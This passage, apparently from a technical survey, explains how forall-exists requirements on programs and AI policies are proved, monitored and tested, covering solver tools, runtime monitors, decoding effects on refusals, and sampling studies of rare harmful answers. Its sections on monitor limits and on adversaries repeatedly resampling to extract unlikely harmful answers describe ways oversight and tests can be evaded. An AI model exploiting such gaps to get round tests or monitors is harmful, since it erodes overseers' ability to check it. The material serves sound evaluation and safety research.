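4. It asks an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas about numbers and other data, whether every result of the first program has a permitted value of μ that makes the results match.

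Suppose one program picks any whole number x ≥ 9, another picks any whole number y ≥ 2, and the requirement is that the second can always match the first. The question for the solver is, in simplified form:

∀x ≥ 9 ∃μ ≥ 2. μ = x

This is true, since μ can be x itself. If the programs swap roles, the claim becomes ∀x ≥ 2 ∃μ ≥ 9. μ = x, which fails for x = 2.

ForEx needs no prophecies because it leaves μ open until the first run has finished. *Predicate abstraction for hyperliveness verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) describes HyPA, which uses a similar method for programs that run forever. HyPA uses a game in which the player can pause the witness run until the relevant choice has occurred in the other run. The user has to supply a finite list of facts about the variables, such as "x is equal on both runs", and the game tracks only those.

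Loops are harder because the two runs may repeat them a different number of times. In one of Beutner's examples, the first program multiplies a number by four x times, and the second doubles it 2x times if it makes the right choices. ForEx matches each round of the first loop with two rounds of the second, so it only has to show that the two numbers are equal after each group of rounds. It guesses these groupings and the facts that hold between rounds, then checks them.

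ForEx succeeded on each of ten small forall-exists programs from HyPA's test set, taking between 0.6 and 2 seconds. Beutner had replaced the endless loops in these programs with loops of some fixed but arbitrary length. ForEx also solved six of eight programs from the test set of an older tool, PCSat, in under 3 seconds each, though it needed human hints on two of the six. PCSat solved all eight in 26 to 123 seconds each. ForEx failed on the other two because it cannot prove that a loop in the witness run ends, and a run that never ends produces no result to match. It also failed on 3 of 11 k-safety problems, where the right way to match the loops depends on the values the programs have reached. The method is complete for programs without loops. For other programs, a failure does not show that the requirement is false, and refuting it requires separate techniques.

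### From 90 latches to a language model

These systems have far fewer states than a learned policy. The 90 latches of the Bakery protocol allow about 10²⁷ states. A language model's state is its context. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10²⁸ six-token contexts, and real contexts run to thousands of tokens.

Model checkers can describe huge sets of states with short formulas when each step follows simple rules, so the number of states alone does not rule out a proof. But a language model computes each step from all its parameters. Larsen's models, which are small by current standards, have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so a formula for generating a single token would have to represent billions of multiplications and additions. None of the tools described here has handled a formula close to that size.

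Engineers can leave the network out of the proof by assuming that it may output anything and reasoning only about the software around it. This works for the "for all" part of a requirement, because a stop button that halts the system whatever the network outputs also halts it for the outputs the network really produces. The assumption fails when the network has to supply the witness, because a network that may output anything may also refuse, so even policy Q would pass. In Beutner's program logic, the behaviours used for the "for all" runs must therefore include every real one and may include extras, while those used for the witness must all be real but need not be complete.

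The most promising requirements to prove are therefore those whose witness depends on ordinary code or on a person. One example is the requirement that, whatever the model writes, the supervisor can still select refusal and the software will carry it out. The proof covers the supervisor's menu and the code behind it, and remains valid when a developer retrains the model.

### What AI-written proofs change

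Anthropic reported in October 2026 that AI now writes large formal proofs about ordinary software. This could greatly reduce the work of using the methods above, because most of them depend on something a person has had to invent, such as a strategy, a prophecy or a fact that holds in every round of a loop. An AI system can propose these instead, and a conventional program checks the result, so nobody has to trust the AI. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) point out that a strategy is an easily checked certificate, and checking one is often easier than finding it.

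However, a proof only shows that a model of the system meets a stated requirement, and either the model or the statement can be wrong. In an example from Macedo and Pacheco, conference reviewers submit verdicts and an editor decides which articles to accept. The secrecy requirement is generalized noninterference, so a reviewer must not be able to infer anything about the reviews of articles assigned only to others. Macedo and Pacheco's tool reports that the requirement holds if the editor picks any verdict that the article's own reviewers gave, and that it fails if the editor may pick from the verdicts on all articles. The two models differ only in the line that describes the editor's choice. If real editors also look at the other articles, for example to keep to a quota, a correct proof about the first model does not show that the real conference meets the requirement.

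A mistake in the requirement is just as hard for a proof checker to detect. The forall-exists formula for the two doors is true, and an AI system could write a proof of it that passes every check, but the policy could still end up in front of the wrong door.

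## Can testing confirm or refute that a safe run exists?

A developer who cannot prove that a learned policy has a safe run can still look for one by running the policy many times. Finding one proves that a safe run exists, but a long series of unsafe runs doesn't rule one out, because the next run might be safe. If the policy must have a safe run for every possible input, testing alone usually cannot confirm or refute that it does.

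### What a finite number of runs can settle

The table uses the assistant from the earlier examples. The tester sees only requests and answers, and can start the assistant as often as they like.

| Requirement | What refutes it | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Every run on a harmful request refuses | One run that helps | Nothing |
| The same request always gets the same answer | Two runs with the same request and different answers | Nothing |
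| Some run refuses | Nothing | One run that refuses |
| Every harmful request on a finite list can get a refusal | Nothing | One refusal for each request on the list |
| Every harmful request can get a refusal, with no limit on the number of requests | Nothing | Nothing |

If H1 and H2 are the only possible requests, the runs (H1, refuse) and (H2, refuse) confirm requirement 3, since no later run can undo them. If a request can be a text of any length, there is always another request that nobody has tried. A language model's context has a maximum length, so the number of possible requests is finite. There are still far too many to try them all, so the last row applies in practice.

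Clarkson and Schneider explain the "nothing" entries by what an observer of a black box can see. The observer's finite set of unfinished runs shows what the system permits, but not what it excludes. They considered another definition, under which an observation would also record exclusions. After seeing one run that starts with a and one that starts with b, the observer would conclude that no run starts with c. They rejected this definition because c may not have come up yet. Similarly, a thousand runs in which the assistant helps with H1 show that it can help, but not that it can't refuse.

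### Watching a system in use

A monitor is a program that reads a system's runs while the system is in use and reports whether a requirement is satisfied, violated or still undecided. According to *Constraint-Based Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019), Agrawal and Bonakdarpour were the first to study monitors for HyperLTL. They worked on k-safety requirements and their negations, which k runs are always enough to confirm. They also identified types of formula that a monitor can handle and defined "monitorable" for HyperLTL. A formula is monitorable if, whatever the monitor has read so far, some further observations would permanently settle whether the formula holds.

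Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, prove exactly when this fails for formulas of the form ∀π ∃π′. G R(π, π′), where R compares the current states of the two runs. Such a formula is not monitorable if and only if R meets two conditions:

- Some state does not match itself, so a run cannot always serve as its own witness.
- Every state matches at least one possible state, so no run rules out a witness by itself.

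An example is the requirement that every run has an opposite, meaning a run on which the label a is true at exactly the steps where it is false on the first. After a monitor has read any finite number of unfinished runs, the system might still contain every possible sequence of states, so that each run has its opposite. Or there might be a later step at which a is true on every run, so that no run has an opposite. Both systems fit everything the monitor has read, so it can never reach a verdict.

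If every state matches itself under R, each run is its own witness and the formula is always true. If some state matches nothing, a single run that reaches that state refutes the formula.

Requirement 3 has a different form but a similar problem, because the verdict on the runs seen so far can change back and forth. The single run (H1, refuse) satisfies the requirement, adding (H2, help) violates it, and then adding (H2, refuse) satisfies it again. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) describes a monitor that identifies formulas whose verdict further runs cannot change and gives definite answers for them. "Some run refuses" is such a formula once a run has refused.

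Whether a formula can be monitored also depends on how the runs reach the monitor. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three cases: a fixed number of runs arrive in parallel, runs arrive one after another up to a known limit, or runs arrive one after another without a limit. In the first two cases, an algorithm can decide for any HyperLTL formula whether it is monitorable, though the problem is PSPACE-complete. In the third, most formulas that mix "for all" and "there is" are not monitorable.

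Testing can always give a verdict if the question is limited to a finite set of stored runs. Suppose a company stores 10,000 conversations and checks whether, for every stored run on a harmful request, some stored run on the same request refuses. If the check passes, the assistant can refuse every harmful request in the log, though other requests remain untested. If it fails, at least one harmful request in the log has no stored refusal, but the assistant might still be able to refuse it.

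Running copies in parallel lets a tester try to produce the witness deliberately. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a messaging app that must keep the user's address book secret. For every run, there must be a run with an empty address book and the same public outputs. A tester could start a second copy of the app with an empty address book, give both copies the same public inputs and compare their outputs. If the outputs match, the second run is the witness. If they differ, a deterministic app has no other run on those inputs that could be the witness, but a nondeterministic app might, because the two copies may have made different choices.

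### Adding knowledge of the system

The results on monitorability treat the system as a black box, where any further run remains possible. Stucki and colleagues propose "gray-box" monitoring, which combines the observed runs with an approximate model of what the system can do. The monitor then needs to consider only the continuations the model allows.

Knowing even a little about the system can change what we can conclude from a run. As noted earlier, the run (H1, help) alone refutes requirement 3 if we know that the assistant gives only one answer to each request.

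Stucki and colleagues applied their method to data minimisation, the principle in European privacy law that organisations should collect only the data they need. Suppose a program collects people's exact ages but uses them only to check that people are adults. A monitor observes one run with the age 30 and another with the age 40. These two runs alone don't prove that the difference is irrelevant, since it might matter in combination with other data. The monitor therefore runs a second program that analyses the source code. If this analysis proves that the two ages always lead to the same result, whatever the other data, the monitor reports a violation. If the analysis is too imprecise to decide, the monitor reports an inconclusive result.

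*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) uses a model in a similar way. The monitor takes candidate witnesses from a program that generates them, instead of waiting to observe one. Its reports of violations are reliable only if the generator covers everything the system can do. If the generator leaves out a real run, the monitor may report that no witness exists when one does. A generated run covers a real one if the two agree on the facts the formula mentions, even if other details differ.

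For an AI system, the difficulty is again the quality of the model. If the model allows the network to give any answer, the monitor can never show that a refusal is missing.

### Proving that there is no witness

A tool with access to a program's source code can refute a forall-exists requirement by finding a run and proving that no other run is a witness for it. *Symbolic execution for refuting ∀∃ hyperproperties* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2025) does this with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of actual values. When the program tests whether x is greater than zero, for example, the tool follows both branches and records the condition for each. Every path thus gets a formula that describes all the runs along it.

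Tools that search for bugs in this way normally explore only some of the paths. That is good enough if a single bad run proves the bug, but here an unexplored path might contain the witness. Correnson and colleagues therefore explore the second run more thoroughly than the first:

1. The tool sets a number of points at which to compare the two runs.
2. It picks one path for the first run.
3. It collects all paths that the second run could take up to the same number of points.
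4. It asks an SMT solver whether some values on the first path leave no possible match on any of the second paths.
5. If the solver finds such values, they give a concrete run without a witness. If not, the tool tries other paths for the first run, and then more comparison points.

The tool accepts only relations that must hold at every comparison point. A candidate witness that violates the relation at any point fails regardless of what happens later, so a finite part of each run is enough to rule it out.

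Correnson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that counts votes for candidates A and B. The program should treat the candidates alike, so every run should have a mirror image in which their counts are swapped throughout. A faulty version handles a vote for B by setting B's count to A's count plus one, instead of adding one to B's own count. Two votes for A give 2–0, so the mirror image would have to end at 0–2. But the faulty program counts the four possible pairs of votes, AA, AB, BA and BB, as 2–0, 1–2, 1–1 and 0–1, so the run with two votes for A has no witness.

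Correnson and colleagues tested their tool on programs from the test set of an older tool, ORHLE. The new tool could read 15 programs that violated their requirements, and it found 14 of the violations, each in less than 0.2 seconds. It missed the violation in a program that may loop forever without reaching a comparison point. Unlike ORHLE, the new tool doesn't need a person to supply facts about the program's loops.

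An earlier version of the paper, *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (2025), already contained this result. The journal version, dated December 2025, adds corrections, proofs and further experiments. In one of these experiments, the tool was run on 15 programs that meet their requirements. It proved 14 of them correct, each in less than 0.25 seconds, by checking every path and finding no violation. The tool can prove a program correct this way only if it can finish checking all the paths. On most programs with endless loops and no violation, it would keep searching.

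The journal version also compares the new tool with AutoHyper, the model checker that enumerates a system's states one by one, on 56 versions of a program in which one number eventually grows past a limit. The new tool found the violation in under 30 seconds even in the hardest versions. AutoHyper and two other tools came close to the 30-minute time limit or exceeded it, and AutoHyper needed more than the available 1,024 GiB of memory on some versions.

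These results fill a gap left by ForEx, which can prove forall-exists requirements for programs but cannot refute them. However, the new tool shows only the run that lacks a witness. It gives no readable explanation of why no witness exists, and Correnson and colleagues leave providing one to future work. The method also needs formulas that a solver can handle, so a neural network's size is as much of an obstacle here as it is for proofs.

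### Comparing runs of a learned policy

People who test learned policies therefore mostly run them and look at the results. Often nobody can say exactly what the right behaviour would be in a given situation, but it may still be clear how the behaviour in two situations should compare. Metamorphic testing checks such comparisons. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, present an open-source tool that supports this and other ways of testing policies trained by reinforcement learning. They define a metamorphic relation for a program P as

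∀x ∀y. r(x, y) → s(P(x), P(y))

where x and y are inputs, r says which inputs to compare, and s says how the resulting executions must be related.

In one of their tests, Gross and colleagues used Cart Pole, a simulation in which a policy moves a cart to balance a pole on it. The task is easier if the pole starts closer to upright. A policy has a bug if it succeeds from one starting position but fails from an easier one. They found more than 100 such bugs in a trained policy, without having to decide which positions a good policy should succeed from.

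If the policy is deterministic, this is a 2-safety requirement, because two runs are enough to refute it. Other comparisons need more runs. Suppose a model compares essays in pairs and picks the better one. If it ranks A above B and B above C, it should also rank A above C. Refuting this takes three runs, so it is a 3-safety requirement. In every case, the tester looks for a combination of runs that should not occur together, so the test cannot detect that a run is missing.

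A metamorphic test can approximate a check of an existential requirement if the tester decides in advance how to construct the witness. For example, a tester could halve the debt listed in each rejected loan application and check whether the model now approves the loan. If it does, the applicant has recourse, provided they can actually reduce their debt that much. If it doesn't, some other change might still work. Failing the test therefore does not refute the existence of recourse, which is a weaker requirement than the one tested.

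### Testing a policy that samples its actions

The definition of a metamorphic relation treats P(x) as a single execution, but a stochastic policy can have many executions on the same input. Suppose a policy balances the pole in 90% of attempts from a hard starting position and in 95% from an easier one. It does better from the easier position, as it should. But if a tester makes one attempt from each position, there is a 4.5% chance (0.9 × 0.05) that the policy succeeds from the hard position and fails from the easier one. In 1,000 such comparisons, the tester would report about 45 bugs that are due only to chance.

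Gross and colleagues mention stochastic policies when they explain adversarial attacks, which alter a policy's observations to make it act differently. The attack they describe treats the policy's most probable action as the correct one and changes the observation to steer the policy away from it. This tests how stable the most probable action is, but not which less likely actions the policy might also take.

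A tester can remove the randomness by making the policy always take its most probable action. Results become repeatable, but the test now applies to a different policy, which lacks runs that can determine whether the original meets a requirement. Suppose policy P, which can refuse or help with both harmful requests, helps in 60% of cases. The deterministic version always helps and is indistinguishable from Q, so the tester would conclude that P fails requirement 3, although it passes. If P instead refuses in 60% of cases, the deterministic version always refuses and is indistinguishable from S. The tester would conclude that P passes requirement 1, although it fails.

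Fixing the seed of the random number generator also makes a run repeatable, but a tester can still find the policy's other runs by trying many seeds. However, a test with a single seed and temperature would have recorded only one answer to the request in Larsen's experiment that drew refusals, partial answers and compliant ones.

### Capability tests and safety tests

A capability test checks whether an AI model can do something, such as break into a computer network, and one success confirms that it can. A safety test checks whether a model always avoids something, such as helping with an attack, and one failure shows that it doesn't. If testers find no success in a capability test, or no failure in a safety test, the result is inconclusive.

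For dangerous abilities, this means that testing can prove a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. "The model cannot break into this network" is a claim about every run, as is "the model never helps with an attack". A developer who relies on a model's inability needs support for a universal claim, which a series of failed attempts cannot prove.

A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the ability or because of weak elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to get the model to show what it can do. They may have used a poor prompt, withheld a tool the model needed, or stopped too early. On the leg-counting task described earlier, testers who allowed one attempt per question would have missed most of the questions the base model could solve.

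A safety test that uses only one search method can also give an incomplete picture of when a policy fails. Gross and colleagues tested a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, varying the initial forces on the craft. They searched for crashes and other failures with random testing and with two guided methods that focus on cases likely to reveal failures. The guided methods found particular clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the craft was pushed down and to the right.

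One way to judge a test that finds nothing is to try the same method on a model known to have the ability. If the method fails there too, its failure on the new model is no evidence of safety. If it succeeds, the result on the new model is stronger evidence, although the new model might need a different prompt or more attempts to show the ability.

"The assistant can refuse" has the logical form of a capability claim, with refusal as the success. Testing can confirm this reassuring claim, at least for a finite list of requests. A company could easily do so by repeating a harmful request until the assistant refuses once, and then truthfully report that it can refuse. If the assistant complied a million times in a row, that would be strong evidence that refusal is very rare, but it would not prove refusal impossible.

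## What does "some run" mean when a policy samples its actions?

When a language model samples each word directly from its softmax probabilities, every word has a nonzero chance of being chosen. The model can therefore refuse any request, and can also comply with any harmful one, however its developer trained it. So neither "some run refuses" nor "every run refuses" can distinguish a good model of this kind from a bad one.

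### Why every text is possible

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which must be above zero. In plain sampling, the program draws the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

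The rest is a short derivation:

1. The exponential of any finite number is above zero, even if the number is very negative. Every token therefore has a probability above zero at every step.
2. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the marker that ends it.
3. A product of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so every text within the length limit has a probability above zero.

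The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. Here it contains every text that fits within the model's length limit, including a polite refusal, a set of harmful instructions and a page of random punctuation.

Changing the temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but never makes any of them zero. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, four tokens have the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Halving the temperature lowers the last probability to 0.1%, and doubling the temperature raises it to 7.9%.

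Requirement 3 from the earlier example is that for every run on a harmful request, some run on the same request refuses. Suppose a model has learned to help with everything, and gives each of the ten tokens in a short refusal a probability of one in a thousand. The refusal then has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the model still meets the requirement. Requirement 1, that every run on a harmful request refuses, has the opposite problem. A model that complies once in 10³⁰ attempts fails it, and so does a model that always seems to comply. If only the support counts, every plainly sampled model is the same policy, one that may refuse or help with any request.

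Training cannot change these verdicts. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes many common training methods as reweighting, meaning that outputs that were possible before training remain possible afterwards, only less likely. It concludes that reweighting alone can't delete harmful behaviour. This is true under plain sampling, but reweighting can't delete refusals or random punctuation either. The result also doesn't establish how often the harmful behaviour occurs, which could be daily or effectively never.

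### How the decoder removes runs

The decoder, the part of the software that picks tokens, often discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to exactly zero and rescale those of the kept tokens. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) calls such a rule a "support-selection rule".

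This truncation can remove most of the vocabulary. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) gives the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models as temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. The top-k setting leaves at most 20 tokens at each step, from a vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands.

The same weights can therefore pass a requirement with one decoder and fail it with another. Suppose only two first tokens are possible in response to a harmful request, one that always leads to a refusal and one that always leads to help.

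| Decoder | Refusal token 98%, help token 2% | Refusal token 2%, help token 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | may refuse or help | may refuse or help |
| Top-p 0.95 | always refuses | always helps |
| Greedy | always refuses | always helps |

With truncation, "every run refuses" can be true of the first model, and "some run refuses" is false of the second. Real models are harder to judge because they can begin a refusal in many ways, or start to help and then stop.

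With top-p sampling, temperature also affects the support. For the four tokens above, a top-p of 0.95 keeps two tokens at temperature 0.5, three at temperature 1 and all four at temperature 2. Temperature doesn't affect the support with top-k sampling, because it never changes the order of the scores.

A decoder setting that changes whether the property holds may make little practical difference. *SafeChain* (2025) tested models that reason at length before answering, using a score called Safe@K, the share of requests on which all K answers are safe. For one model, the score fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing the top-p and top-k settings had no significant effect.

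Limited numerical precision also shrinks the support. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−110) rounds to zero, so a token whose score is far enough below the best one becomes impossible. The random number generator shrinks the support further. With the model, context and hardware conditions fixed, the generator's starting state determines the whole output, so a server that starts it from a 64-bit seed for each request can give at most 2⁶⁴ different outputs to a prompt, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. Almost all texts are therefore impossible on that server. Whether a particular very unlikely refusal is possible depends on the generator, whose design is unrelated to safety.

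### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Setting T to zero in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so programs usually decode greedily at this setting instead. Each prompt should then have one run, but in practice the output still varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen3 model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

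The cause is that computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of these additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that these small differences can change the chosen token when the top candidates are almost equally probable. The model then generates all later tokens from a different context.

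The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab wrote numerical routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 texts were identical. The routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt such routines.

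These effects occasionally change whether a model refuses. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran three small models with greedy decoding on the same prompts under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of the safety verdicts changed, but after checking 63 candidate cases by hand, Kadadekar judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a second study with 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 in the other direction. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which the verdict had changed, it changed again in 22 with the ordinary routines and in none with routines whose results don't depend on batch size.

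*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0 to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed when greedy tests were repeated. So a greedy model may have a refusing run that occurs only when the server is busy, and the user cannot know how likely that run is.

### Counting attempts

When the probabilities are known, the useful question is how often an event will occur in n attempts. If the attempts are independent and the event has probability p on each, it occurs at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and every time with probability pⁿ.

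| Event | Probability per attempt | Attempts | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 0.000001 | 100 | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| The model gives a harmful answer | 0.001 | 1,000 | 63% | almost 0% |
| An agent completes its task | 0.9 | 8 | 99.999999% | 43% |

The first model "can refuse", but a supervisor who asks it 100 times has one chance in 10,000 of seeing a refusal. In the second row, the expected number of harmful answers is one, yet the chance of seeing none is 37%. The agent in the third row almost certainly succeeds at least once in eight attempts, but it is also more likely than not to fail at least once.

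Researchers who test agents have names for the last two columns. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) even writes pass@k with an existential quantifier, as the probability that there exists a correct run among the k. For a success probability θ per attempt:

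pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ

pass^k = θᵏ

Pass@k and pass^k are graded forms of "some run succeeds" and "every run succeeds". As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 if the success probability θ is above zero, and pass^k approaches 0 if θ is below one. Under plain sampling, θ is strictly between zero and one for any model that can write both a successful and an unsuccessful answer. The limits are therefore the same for every such model, but at finite k both metrics still differ between models with different θ.

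The right measure and value of k depend on how people use the system. For a programmer who asks for ten solutions and can recognise a correct one, the relevant measure is pass@10. If an agent serves eight customers without supervision and each needs a correct result, the relevant measure is pass^8.

Testers have to estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. If c out of N attempts succeed, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives these estimates for a task, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

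pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k)

*AgentWorld* (2026) applies them to an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The estimate of pass@8 is 100%, because with only two failures, any eight of the trials include a success. The estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That interpretation is too confident, because if the true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The estimator is correct on average, but with ten trials and k = 8 it can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. More trials give a finer scale, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 20 for each of its 507 tasks.

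### When an event never turns up

If all attempts have the same result, the usual formula for the standard error gives zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this does not make the true probability exactly zero or one. It is better to ask how large the probability could be without making the observed result surprising.

If an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 samples without a harmful answer, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a harmful answer is below about 0.3%. After a million compliant answers in a row, the tester can say with the same confidence that the probability of a refusal is below about three in a million.

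This is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard result that also covers samples in which the event does occur. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose using the bound to test unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget certain information. Tests with greedy decoding suggested the unlearning had worked, but when they sampled from the models, they found leaked information with every unlearning method they tested.

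The 3/n bound depends on several assumptions:

- **Independent samples from one distribution.** The model, prompt and decoder settings must stay the same, and one sample must not influence another.
- **The right prompts.** Repeating one prompt gives a bound for that prompt only. For a bound on average use, the tester needs a random sample of the prompts that users will send.
- **A reliable judge.** If the person or program that labels the answers misses half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles to 6/n. In Larsen's experiment, the labelling model sometimes gave identical answers different labels.
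- **Complete reporting.** A tester who discards a series with a harmful answer and reports only the next, clean series can't use the bound.

### Studies of rare answers

Ordinary safety tests often take one answer per prompt, which gives little information about rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, comparing one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. The requests used no tricks to get round the safety training. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

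| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The true figure for every model under plain sampling is 100%, by the support argument. But the figures measured with 10,000 samples differ widely between models, even between two that looked equally safe under greedy decoding.

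A language model judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, then with this many answers per request, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests that drew no harmful answers. But such errors probably explain only a small part of the higher figures, because the same judge flagged nothing for 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B.

Taking 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They sampled from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. For example, if the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. This produced similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The altered model must be able to produce every answer the original can, so it helps that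 softmax gives every text a positive probability.

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that the probability is low for another.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the risk from prompts that nobody has tested. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt, fitted a curve to the ten highest values and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. If prompt i has probability pᵢ and each of n prompts gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

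1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The method uses 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts. 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover people who adapt their requests to the model's answers.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tried to stop sampling from weakening refusals. They tested seven models on 2,650 prompts at temperature 2, with ten samples per prompt. On prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, 91.9% of the sampled answers were refusals. But for 14.5 to 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent answer that was not a refusal. This second figure is a "some run" measure with k = 10, unlike the first, which averages over samples.

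Their remedy is to start decoding greedily and check whether the answer begins like a refusal. If it does, the software returns the greedy refusal; otherwise it discards the text and samples as usual. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3%. It works by removing runs, since a prompt whose greedy answer begins like a refusal can now produce only that answer. It does not help with harmful requests that the model complies with under greedy decoding.

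How many samples testers need depends on what they want to find out. Larsen recommends at least three per prompt, because for one model the majority label from three samples matched the majority label from 20 about 95% of the time. But three samples are far too few to find rare answers. If a harmful answer has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, three samples will miss it about 86% of the time.

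### When nobody knows the probabilities

Some of an agent's behaviour depends on things that have no known distribution. Hydari and Iqbal list changing web pages, live databases and tools that fail to respond in time, none of which a random seed can control. Thinking Machines Lab describes the load from other users as "a nondeterministic property of the system" from an individual user's point of view. A nondeterministic model suits these cases because a developer can treat a tool's failure as possible, and require the agent to handle it, even without being able to estimate how often it will happen.

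It is also useful when an adversary can choose among the outcomes. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.1%, someone who repeats the request 5,000 times has about a 99.3% chance of getting it at least once. They can also change the request. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its theoretical framework, that for any behaviour with a positive probability, there are prompts that can trigger it. It is therefore prudent to assume that such an adversary will get a harmful answer even if it is unlikely. Counting every answer in the full support of a plainly sampled model is still too pessimistic, because nobody can make 10³⁰ attempts.

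The same reasoning gives little reassurance about unlikely refusals, since users who want a harmful answer won't keep trying until the model refuses. A supervisor could instead sample several answers and return a refusal if there is one. But if the model refuses 1% of the time, ten samples will include a refusal only 9.6% of the time.

A nondeterministic model is most informative when something other than softmax limits the options. For example, if an agent's software has no tool for asking a person for help, the agent can't ask, no matter which words the model samples.

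## Can probabilities state the requirement, and can a policy be trained to meet it?

For a policy that samples its actions, "the assistant can refuse" can become "for each harmful request, the assistant refuses with probability at least 0.999". This requirement sets a minimum probability of refusal and doesn't compare runs. Logics that combine probabilities with several quantifiers are needed only when one probability has to match another, such as the refusal rates for two wordings of a request. Researchers have also trained policies directly on forall-exists formulas. Their method makes a policy more likely to satisfy the formula but doesn't guarantee that it will.

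### Markov chains, decision processes and schedulers

In a Markov chain, each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. Once a request has arrived, an assistant with fixed weights and decoder settings is a Markov chain, because its context determines the probabilities of the next token. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. The MDP doesn't determine which action the system takes.

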